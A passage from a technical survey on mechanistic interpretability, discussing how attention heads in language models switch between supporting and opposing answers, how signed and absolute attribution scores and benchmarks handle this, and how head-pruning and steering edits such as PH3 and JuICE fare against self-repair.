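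How similar two inputs look to a person is only a rough guide, however, to whether a head will play the same role in both. Heads 18.10 and 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B switched between supporting and opposing an answer when only the topic differed. But when Jin and colleagues rewrote their false sentences about capitals as longer documents, a change much like the one that reversed two heads in Gemma-2b, removing heads they had selected on the short version still raised GPT-2 XL's rate of memory answers from 47.2% to 93.3%.

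These last two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues removed several heads together, and the combined effect can keep its direction even if some heads reverse. The two models may also differ, as GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B did when the topic changed. It would help to measure the signed contributions of the same heads in both models on the same short and long prompts.

Whether a model's answer changes between prompts does not show whether any head has switched between supporting and opposing an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer when a false statement about a capital was followed by a question in the usual format. When the statement was instead followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the memory answer 95% of the time. A change in wording that is trivial to a person can thus reverse a model's answer,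 but the cause could be a few heads switching between support and opposition or many heads changing in strength. The labels "memory head" and "context head" are safest as descriptions of a head's effect on the prompts tested. The copy suppression results suggest that a rule for what a head reads and writes will predict whether it supports or opposes an answer on new prompts better than either label.

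## Why changing roles make heads hard to identify

To find the heads behind a behaviour, researchers usually score every head on many prompts, average the scores and keep the few heads that rank highest. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used this procedure on models trained on protein sequences. The researchers averaged each component's score over 500 pairs of inputs, ranked the components by absolute score, and added them in that order until the selection reproduced 85% of the model's performance. They repeated the search with five random samples of data.

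*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that such a search estimates a population mean:

μ_h = average of S_h(x, x′) over all inputs of the chosen kind

Here S_h(x, x′) is the score of head h on input x, measured against an altered input x′. The mean score depends on both the model and the inputs the researcher samples. If a head's role changes with the input, the mean may also not match the head's score on any single input.

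### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose head A contributes +1 to the readout on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, while head B contributes +0.3 on every input. Head A's signed mean is 0, so it ranks below B by that measure and would probably be left off a list of the top heads. Its mean absolute effect is 1, so it ranks first by that measure. But a head that contributes +1 on every input, or −1 on every input, would also have a mean absolute effect of 1, so this measure doesn't show that head A's effect changes sign.

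A head's signed mean contribution also depends on the mix of inputs. If head A contributes +1 on a fraction p of the inputs and −1 on the rest, its signed mean is 2p − 1.

| Share of inputs on which head A contributes +1 | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 65% | +0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 35% | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
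| 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Head A has a higher signed mean than head B only if it supports the answer on more than 65% of the inputs. Two researchers using the same method on the same model could therefore disagree about whether head A matters, just because one of them included a larger share of prompts on which it supports the answer.

"Ranking by absolute effect" can mean taking the absolute value either after or before averaging, as the two columns on the right show. Ranking by the absolute value of the average still misses head A when the mix is close to even, but ranking by the average of the absolute values finds it with any mix.

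Small samples add to the problem. With 25 prompts drawn from an even mix, head A's signed mean will differ from zero by at least 0.2 about 42% of the time, with either sign equally likely. Repeating the search on new prompts could then give head A the opposite label, even though the head and the kind of prompt are the same.

Ranking heads by signed mean contribution would have missed two heads in Pythia-6.9B whose contributions changed sign with the topic and so averaged close to zero.

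### Cancellation in attribution scores

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, discussed this kind of cancellation while developing a faster way to score the parts of a model. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the readout changes as each component's output changes. For a head, the estimate is

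estimated effect = [c_h(x′) − c_h(x)] · g_h(x)

where c_h(x) is the head's output on the original input, c_h(x′) is its output on the altered one, and g_h(x) is the gradient of the readout with respect to that output.

Kramár and colleagues defined a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect. In their estimates, however, they took the absolute value on each pair of prompts and then averaged. They made the change because positive and negative effects often cancelled across a set of prompts, which could make an important component look unimportant when the estimates were also imprecise. They measured the cancellation as

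cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The ratio is 0 if a component always pushes in the same direction and 1 if its positive and negative effects cancel completely. Head A has a ratio of 1 with an even mix and 0.2 with a 90% mix, and head B has a ratio of 0. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio for models of several sizes on the task of choosing between two names, but they did not test how many important components a signed average would miss.

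A high ratio doesn't prove that a head changes role, because a head whose effects are tiny and vary at random around zero would also have a ratio near 1. The ratio is informative only for heads with large effects on individual prompts, and even then a researcher has to find out how the prompts with positive effects differ from those with negative ones.

Effects can also cancel within a single prompt, when a head's direct effect on the answer opposes its indirect effect through later layers. If the two nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either can make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This recovers components that the simpler method misses, but the score again has no sign.

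Gradients can also get the sign wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. Attribution patching treats this response as a straight line. They proposed a reliability score, which divides the estimated effect of the line's curvature by the estimate itself:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)

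Here δ is the change in the component's output, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout. A score well below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means the omitted curvature could change its size or sign. The score tends to be high when the estimated effect is close to zero, as it is for a head near the point where its role reverses. A reversal that appears only in gradient estimates therefore needs checking with real patches. For the doubtful cases, Zhang and Wang suggest a correction that takes less computation than patching. Its most accurate form reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

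### How benchmarks treat negative heads

The choice between signed and absolute scores also affects how researchers judge their methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of methods for finding circuits (the groups of components behind a behaviour), keeps only the highest-ranked components and measures how much of the model's performance remains. It combines the results for circuits of every size into two scores. The first is the area under the curve of performance against circuit size, which rewards methods for finding components that help. The second is the area between that curve and the full model's performance, where smaller is better.

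For the second score, the benchmark ranks components by absolute value. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that this penalises a method for correctly giving a head a large negative score, because the head then enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's performance. Similarly, ranking individual connections between components by absolute score can select connections with opposing effects, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) notes.

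A circuit that leaves out negative heads and keeps only supporting ones can perform better than the whole model. It then gets a higher first score, even though it misrepresents how the model works. Neither score measures whether a method gets a head's sign right on individual inputs, so a method could do well on both without detecting any reversals.

### Ranking heads by the size of their effect

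In three Pythia models, Wang compared a ranking of heads by effect size with the writers (heads that support the correct label) and cancellers (heads that oppose it). For each model and task, Wang replaced heads with their average output and listed the 20 whose replacement had the largest effect in either direction. The table pools the results for the three models.

| Task family | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
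|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Modular | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

On the hierarchical rules, the top 20 heads in the ranking included most of the cancellers and almost none of the writers, and the reverse was true on the modular rules. The low counts are no better than chance, since 20 heads picked at random from each model would include about two of the writers on the hierarchical rules and one of the cancellers on the modular rules. A researcher who looked only at the top 20 could conclude that the important heads mostly hurt the model on one task and mostly help it on the other.

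However, this difference doesn't mean that the heads changed role. In Pythia-1B, heads 10.2, 11.6 and 13.1 are cancellers on both families. All three are in the top 20 on the hierarchical rules, and none is on the modular rules. Yet their direct effects, as a share of the change in the readout between the two rules, were similar on both:

| Head in Pythia-1B | Direct effect, hierarchical | Direct effect, modular |
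|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | −15.4% | −11.1% |
| 11.6 | −10.9% | −11.2% |
| 13.1 | −20.2% | −17.5% |

The heads dropped off the list even though they did much the same thing as before. A head's rank depends on what all the other heads do, so it can fall even if the head doesn't change.

Wang's comparison doesn't isolate the difference between signed and absolute scores, because the writer and canceller labels reflect only direct effects, while the ranking also includes indirect ones. Most heads in the top 20 were neither writers nor cancellers. They may have acted mainly through later components, or done something that had little to do with the rule.

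Backup heads can also distort a ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) first scored GPT-2 Small's name-copying heads and their backups the standard way, by patching them and letting all later components respond. The backups scored 0.74, while the primary heads, which normally copy the name, scored only 0.14 because the backups compensated when they were patched. The researchers then patched heads while holding some later components at their original values, and averaged over many choices of which components to hold. This reversed the ranking, with the primary heads at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. A head's score therefore depends on whether other heads can respond to the patch, as well as on the input.

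### When the list of heads changes with the prompts

One way to check a selection is to keep the heads fixed and test them on different prompts. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, did this with very artificial inputs, which let them change one thing at a time. Each prompt contained a total of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The researchers measured how much Pythia-410M's preference changed when the prompt had 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and looked for the heads responsible.

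They arranged the letters in four ways: all the Bs first, all the Cs first, alternating, or in random order. Removing between 1 and 12 heads, selected separately for each arrangement, eliminated 66% to 92% of the effect. The same heads also mattered for other numbers of Bs and Cs. To test whether they mattered for other arrangements, the researchers selected eight heads on one arrangement and patched them on another. They scored the result as

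match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

where Δ is the normal difference in preference between the two counts, and Γ is the change that the patch produces. A match of 1 means that the patch reproduces the difference exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the model alone. Across the pairs of arrangements, the match ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. A negative match isn't necessarily a reversal, however. A single patch would score −0.84 if it moved the preference in the wrong direction, but also if it moved it almost three times too far in the right one.

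The choice of answer words also mattered. The researchers tested fixed sets of heads with 256 pairs of words in all four arrangements. Only 6% of these conditions showed strong reuse, where removing the heads eliminated at least 85% of the effect and patching them gave a match of at least 0.70. The heads had some effect in many of the other conditions.

Some of the influence did carry over to ordinary language. In another task, the model read 16 reports and had to answer whether more of them supported one state, such as a shop being open, than the other. Removing eight heads selected on the letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports. The experiment can't show whether the heads selected on the letter prompts help weigh evidence in both tasks or just help write "yes" or "no".

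Finding different heads for different inputs is weak evidence that the computation differs. When Li and colleagues repeated their head selection with the answers "A" and "B", the new set had an overlap of only 0.39 with the heads selected for "various" and "successful" (1 means identical sets). Yet removing the original heads still eliminated 70% of the effect for "A" and "B", compared with 86% for the new ones.

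Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a task where models must continue a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, here meaning sets of connections between heads and feed-forward networks, from five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, which would normally suggest that the model handles the two kinds of token differently.

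In experiments by Makou and colleagues, connections found for only one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the conditions were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. The team calls this mismatch "phantom specialization". It probably arises because several routes through the model do the same job, and small differences between samples affect which route the search keeps.

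To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six of these models, they first confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and the method then found the difference. But they did not look for different features within one head, so the circuits would not show whether a polysemantic head handled common and rare tokens in separate directions.

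### A stress test in four steps

Evidence about a head often comes from several tests on the same kind of prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether the output of a head that passes those tests would do the same job in another prompt. The study covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times.

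The test has four steps:

1. **Necessity.** Set the head's output to zero at every position and measure how much less probable the right answer becomes. To count as selective, the head has to do more damage on one kind of question than on any other.
2. **Decodability.** Train a simple classifier to read the kind of question, or the operation it asks for, from the head's output.
3. **Repair within the same prompt.** Remove the head, then restore its original output at only some positions. If restoring it over the prompt repairs the damage, the model needs the head while reading the question. If restoring it over the answer does so, the model needs it while writing.
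4. **Transfer to another prompt.** Take the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation and insert it into a matched prompt that asks for another. If the output carries the operation, the model should now prefer the answer that the first operation would give.

The last step needs controls because inserting anything from another prompt can change the answer's probability. In the same-computation control, both prompts require the same operation but differ in context or wording. In the same-answer control, the prompts have the same answer but require different operations. A patch that carries the operation should have a larger effect than either control and should change which answer the model ranks first.

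Head L0H0 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the first head in the first layer) did well on questions such as what time it will be in three hours, until the last step. Removing the five-head set it leads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of question. Information about the task was readable. Restoring L0H0's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%.

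Quirke then inserted the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise in the same-computation control was 1.338, and even impossible answers became more probable. The patch had carried over a lot of information about the source prompt, not specifically the instruction to add. This is less surprising for a head in the first layer, whose output mostly reflects which words the prompt contains because no earlier layer has processed them.

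Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored over the prompt, and none of them passed the transfer test. One head in Mistral repaired all the damage on questions about dates, but moving its output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001.

These results don't rule out a head that carries an operation in a form that would work elsewhere. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type. It is also uncertain whether the test would detect such a head. Inserting a function vector into a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, so the method can detect information that fills a gap. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny model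 trained for the purpose, one of three training runs produced a state that could override an explicit instruction, but this state was in the residual stream, not in a single head.

A head can also fail the last step despite having a stable function. A copying head follows a stable rule, but its output contains the copied word, not the rule, so moving that output would transfer only the word. The test therefore suits claims that a head's output represents an operation. Swapping the content that the head reads is a better test for a copying rule.

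### Evidence that heads keep their roles across tasks

The best-known evidence for stable roles comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that look very different. One task is to choose between two names. The other, called Colored Objects, describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

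Merullo and colleagues traced each circuit backwards from the answer, patching one path between heads at a time and keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The two tasks used mostly the same heads to detect the repeated word, and mostly the same heads, including 15.14 and 16.15, to copy the answer from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues also checked what these heads attended to and wrote, which gives much better evidence of a shared role than the overlap alone.

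The other seven heads show that a head can keep its function and still have a different effect. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a negative head, 19.1, lowers that name's logit directly. In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt the model's performance. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%. Head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token and has very little effect. Three heads that gather information about the question take the place of these heads in the circuit.

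GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task. Correcting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and correcting only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%.

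This experiment supports the idea that the four heads could do the same job in both tasks but didn't attend to the right words in the second one. Where they attended changed, but what they write after attending to a word stayed useful. Ranking heads by their effect on the colour task would have missed this function, because these four contributed little to the answer or worked weakly against it.

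The 78% figure isn't necessarily typical of other pairs of tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose these two because both seemed to require copying one item from a list, and they note that the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to compare two numbers looks fundamentally different. The result fits reasonably well with the later findings about role changes. Heads are likely to keep their roles when a new task needs the same operation and gives them suitable content to attend to, even if the wording is unfamiliar.

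### What to report about a head

Researchers who make a claim about a head should state which inputs it covers and in what proportions. If they average over several topics or formats, they should also report a separate figure for each, because a different mix could change the sign of the average. Repeating the selection of heads on new samples would show which ones were selected only by chance.

Reporting only one metric can also give a misleading account of what the heads do. Removing both writers and cancellers in Pythia-410M lowered the average support for the correct label on the modular rules by 0.14 nats, but it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains in an average, while accuracy counts only how many answers are right.

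The signed mean and the mean absolute effect are most useful together, because they give the average support and the average opposition:

support = (mean absolute effect + signed mean) / 2

opposition = (mean absolute effect − signed mean) / 2

For head A with a 90% mix, these values are 0.9 and 0.1. They don't show whether the opposition comes from one extreme prompt or many ordinary ones, so a report should also give the share of inputs with each sign and the spread of the effects. Browsing examples in a tool such as HeadVis can then suggest what the inputs with the unusual sign have in common.

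Researchers should also test a claim about a head on a task they didn't use to choose it. They should keep the same heads, since selecting new ones would only show that the second task also has important heads. They can remove random heads from the same layers as a baseline for the damage that any removal would cause. A claim about one head might then read, "On 500 questions about capitals, each with one false statement in the prompt, this head raises the true answer's logit relative to the false one on 90% of questions and lowers it on 10%, by about 1 each time. On questions about official languages, which we did not use to select it, it raises the difference on 60%." This is more useful than the label "memory head" because another researcher could check it and would know where it might fail.

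## Why changing roles make heads hard to edit

Researchers who have found heads that contribute to an error can try to correct it by changing those heads' outputs while the model runs. The three most common edits are setting a head's output to zero, multiplying it by a constant, and adding a fixed direction to it. The table shows how each edit directly changes the readout, where s_h(x) is the head's signed contribution on input x.

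| Edit | New output of the head | Direct change in the readout | What has to stay the same across inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | −s_h(x) | The sign of the head's contribution |
| Scaling by 1 + α | (1 + α) c_h(x) | α s_h(x) | The sign of the head's contribution |
| Adding direction d with strength β | c_h(x) + βd | β (u_A − u_B) · d | Which answer is right, and how later layers use d |

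For example, removing a head that copies a city from the context lowers logit(Paris) minus logit(Rome) by 2.4 when the context names Paris and raises it by 2.4 when the context names Rome. Adding a direction that raises this difference by 1 has the same effect whichever city the head copies, so it also pushes the model towards Paris when Rome is the right answer.

An edit can therefore help on some inputs and hurt on others. Heads 9.3 and 13.5 in Gemma-2b, for example, worked against the false answer after one false sentence but supported it after a false paragraph. An edit can also damage another function of the head. Removing head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small to stop it copying a wrong digit would also make the model worse at completing web addresses. Later components also read the altered residual stream and may change their own output in response, an effect that the formulas in the table leave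 out.

### Pruning memory and context heads

Jin and colleagues based an editing method, PH3, on their division between memory heads and context heads. To score a head, they run the model on a prompt containing a false capital and on a copy that replaces it with a placeholder. They then rerun the original prompt with the target head's output taken from the copy and every other head's output held at its original value. The score is the resulting shift in the model's preference between the two answers. PH3 zeroes the heads that push the model most strongly away from the desired answer, using development data to choose how many.

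In GPT-2 XL, PH3 raised the share of answers from memory from 59.2% to 97.9% on questions about capitals, but the same edit raised it only from 37.2% to 50.9% on questions about countries. Instructing the model to answer from memory lowered the share on capitals to 12.5%. PH3 also improved recall by an average of 6.2% on open-ended questions with retrieved passages.

The scores come from a model in which all other heads are frozen. In the edited model, the outputs of those heads can change, so a head that looked harmful may have a different effect. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not explore how pruning affects a model's original abilities.

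Li and colleagues later tested PH3 on six kinds of factual question and found that the damage can be serious. On prompts without a false statement, Gemma-2b's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, and its accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. Llama-2-7B lost only about 2 percentage points on average. The pruned heads in Gemma-2b may have had an unrelated function, or they may have suppressed the right answer only when the prompt contained a false one.

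### Removing several heads at once

Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefits of removing individual heads add up. They gave Gemma-2b paragraphs with false claims about capitals it could otherwise name correctly. On a small set of these prompts, they looked for heads whose individual removal made the true answer more likely. They then took the heads whose removal helped most and removed them together on the remaining prompts.

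| Heads removed | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best one | 0.12 |
| Best three | 0.24 |
| Best ten | 0.14 |

Removing the seven extra heads as well lowered the probability from about 0.24, although removing any one of them alone had helped. If they had merely been less useful than the first three, the probability would have stayed the same or risen slightly.

Li and colleagues propose that removing a head in an early layer changes what later heads receive. A later head that supports the false answer in the unedited model may then attend to something else and support the true answer. Removing that later head as well takes this support away. They did not report what the later heads attended to or wrote after the early removals, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Setting ten heads to zero could also have damaged the model more generally.

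Their two-layer model of knowledge conflicts shows how such a reversal could happen. The second head relies on the first to find the answer stated in the prompt. Without the first head, the second attends to the subject instead and produces the memorised fact. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Edit | Second head's net effect on the context answer | Second head's net effect on the memory answer |
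|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +1 |
| Remove the first head | 0 | +2.5 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first head and subtract the second head's original output | −3 | +1.5 |

In the unedited model, both heads look like context heads, because removing either one eliminates the context answer's lead. But removing both leaves the model with no preference between the two answers. In the last row, the second head can still write the memorised fact, because the edit subtracts only what that head wrote before the first head was removed.

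### Editing in two runs

Li and colleagues built this kind of subtraction into a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice":

1. **Score the heads.** Take four examples, each written with no false statement, with one false sentence and with a false paragraph. Strengthen or weaken one head at a time by several amounts, and add up the changes in the desired answer's probability separately for each kind of prompt.
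2. **Discard inconsistent heads.** Drop any head with a negative total on any kind of prompt. Keep the five best heads to strengthen and the five best to weaken, or ten of each in larger models.
3. **Record.** Run the model normally and save the outputs of the selected heads.
4. **Edit.** Run the model again and add a multiple of each saved output to whatever the head now writes. Validation data determine the multiples, which range from 0 to 5 for strengthening and from 0 to −3 for weakening.

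The second step should exclude heads such as 9.3 and 13.5, whose effects reverse between the sentence and the paragraph. The last two steps deal with heads that respond to one another's edits. To measure how much the second run adds, Li and colleagues compared JuICE with JuNe ("Just Run Once"), which selects heads in the same way but scales them in a single run:

one run: new output = c′_h + β c′_h

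two runs: new output = c′_h + β c_h

c_h is what the head writes in the unedited model, c′_h is what it writes during the edited run before its own edit, and β is the multiple. c_h and c′_h are the same in the earliest edited layer, because nothing before it has changed, but they can differ in later layers. With β = −1, the single-run version deletes everything the head writes, including any new support for the right answer, while the two-run version keeps that new support.

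The next table gives the share of true answers after a false paragraph, averaged over six kinds of fact. Li and colleagues selected the heads using capitals only.

| Model | No edit | PH3 with 200 examples | One run (JuNe) | Two runs (JuICE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2-1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
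| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |

The second run adds 3 to 21 percentage points. Since JuNe and JuICE select heads in the same way, this is good evidence that how edited heads respond to each other matters. JuNe's lead over PH3 is harder to interpret, because JuNe checks heads on several kinds of prompt and can also strengthen them. With one false sentence, the kind of conflict PH3 was designed for, the methods were much closer on some models. PH3 scored 82.0% on Llama-2-7B against 82.5% for JuICE, and it was slightly ahead on OLMo-7B.

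JuICE did little harm to accuracy on questions without a false statement. The average changed by −0.3 to +9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues also used JuICE for the opposite purpose, making models follow the prompt. Its average score over five datasets was higher than PH3's on all six models. However, on NQ-Swap, whose passages contain substituted answers, context-aware decoding did better than JuICE on three of the models. Context-aware decoding doesn't edit heads. It compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifies the difference. On StableLM2, it scored 37.0%, compared with 13.0% for JuICE.

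JuICE requires a second run of the model and extra memory for the saved outputs, so Li and colleagues don't recommend it when efficiency is the priority. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether the model should rely on what it learned in training or on the prompt. The experiments used base models (models without further training to follow instructions) with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly short answers. They did not test partly relevant passages or measure the effect on unrelated abilities such as writing code. A head that passes the consistency check could still reverse its effect on a kind of prompt the check did not include.

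Rewording the prompts made the edit less effective in some cases. After one false sentence, the edited Gemma-2b's accuracy was 75.3% with the original wording and 64.5% with new wordings, though the unedited model also did worse with the new wordings.

### Self-repair after a removal

Later components also respond to removals when there is no knowledge conflict. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. In one example, after they replaced layer 18's output, layer 20 increased its support for the model's original answer.

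Feed-forward networks that normally lowered this answer's logit also lowered it less after the removal. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so the figure may not apply to single heads. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training, so dropout does not explain its ability to compensate.

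*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended this work to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that directly supported the right token made the model predict that token more strongly. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by scaling every edit by the same factor.

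Part of the repair, very roughly 30% by the study's estimate, comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. This can happen even when no head or feed-forward network comes after the edited head. Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, can cause an especially large change in the stream's size, so the researchers suggest avoiding it or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

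Other repair came from small groups of neurons that had been opposing the head's output. These neurons differed between prompts, which makes the repair hard to prevent by editing them too. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

Scaling a component's output can cause a similar response. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. As they gradually doubled one layer's output, the next layer's opposing output grew approximately linearly. When they removed the output, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction as the missing output.

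The correction depends on the direction of the change. For a small change Δ along certain directions, the next layer responds with about λΔ, so what remains is

net change = (1 + λ) Δ

Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output, which together account for a little over 15% of its variance. For many of them λ was close to −1, so the next layer almost completely cancels the change, while for others it was about 0.5, so the next layer increases the change by about half. Two edits of the same size could therefore have very different effects, depending on their directions.

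The researchers suggest that such corrections may explain why adding a direction often works only at very high strengths, but they did not test this. Their experiments concern whole layers, and feed-forward networks appear to make most of the corrections. GPT-2 and the Phi models they examined did not show the pattern, although removing a single head from GPT-2 Small does trigger compensation.

### Locating an error without being able to correct it

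An accurate account of where a model makes an error may not show how to correct it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases in which a model calculates a determinant or an integral correctly except for one plus or minus sign. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, they measured the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign at each layer.

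In every combination of model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of the errors. The researchers then subtracted a direction associated with minus signs from the residual stream. This edit changed the sign in 4% to 93% of the errors on new examples where the model had written a minus, depending on the model and task. The highest figure comes from only 14 errors. Across all the examples, subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 sign out of 923.

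Phi-4's errors were the most consistently late, with 97% of its determinant errors and 100% of its integral errors arising late, but the edit changed only about 4% of them in either task. On determinants, the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits, and about 15 late layers contributed to that lead. Replacing the outputs of the 15 largest contributors with averages reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits.

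Phi-4's errors are better described as late than as precisely located, although Agarwal and colleagues call it the best-localised model. The last quarter of its 40 layers is a large region, and contributions were spread fairly evenly across the late layers. The researchers did predict that Phi-4 would resist the edit before they scored the new examples, so knowing how many layers write a sign can be more useful than knowing the depth at which its lead peaks.

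The edit also removed correct minus signs along with wrong ones. On determinants, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B and none of 72 correct plus signs. Applying it to every calculation would therefore introduce many new errors.

A change of role did not always stop the edit from working. Layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B pushed towards a minus on determinant errors, whichever sign the model wrote, but on integrals it supported whichever sign the model was writing. Subtracting a fixed direction still changed 39% of the wrong minus signs on determinants and 54% on integrals. This is possible because the subtraction doesn't depend on the sign of the layer's own contribution.

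Most of these sign contributions came from feed-forward networks. Setting candidate heads to zero one at a time reduced the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested heads more directly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on puzzles that required combining six numbers to reach a target and backtracking after a wrong step.

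A classifier could predict from the heads whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the model's working (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The researchers then added directions associated with correctness to the heads. In the best results on 256 puzzles, this corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three or four right ones. Adding the classifier's direction to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven.

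This may be because a fixed direction can't specify the next step, which differs from puzzle to puzzle. The heads could contain information about whether the model is succeeding but nothing that would help it succeed. However, the result comes from a very small model with one task, and directions for simpler behaviours may be easier to use.

### When editing single heads works

An edit changes an answer only if its effect, after later components have responded, is larger than the wrong answer's lead. Suppose removing a head raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one by 2, and later components cancel half of that gain. The remaining gain of 1 would overcome a lead of 0.5, but it would make almost no difference to a lead like the one in Phi-4.

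A single head can substantially affect a model's answers. Yu and colleagues identified a memory head in Pythia-1.4B using questions about capitals. Reversing that head's output made the model follow the prompt on most questions of this kind, but the edit did not generalize to a wider set of facts.

Heads with one well-understood function are better candidates for editing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* informally notes that other components don't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads, or of heads that attend to the previous token. If this is right, edits to these heads should have more predictable effects. Removing small groups of heads can also work on narrow tasks, as it did with five false-label heads in GPT-J.

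Changing what a head attends to can be safer than removing its output. Merullo and colleagues corrected most of GPT-2 Medium's mistakes about colours this way, without causing new ones. Kukreja and colleagues used it to reduce the harm from irrelevant text. Both edits left the heads' output weights alone and depended on knowing which words in the prompt were wrong or irrelevant. In ordinary use, something would have to identify those words first.

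## Adding up signed contributions across heads

A head may support the right answer on one prompt and oppose it on another, but the sum of many heads' contributions can change much less. When one head contributes less, another may contribute more. Whether this happens depends on how the heads' contributions vary together.

### The readout as a sum

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the readout is a sum as well. With the normalisation factor held fixed at its value on input x,

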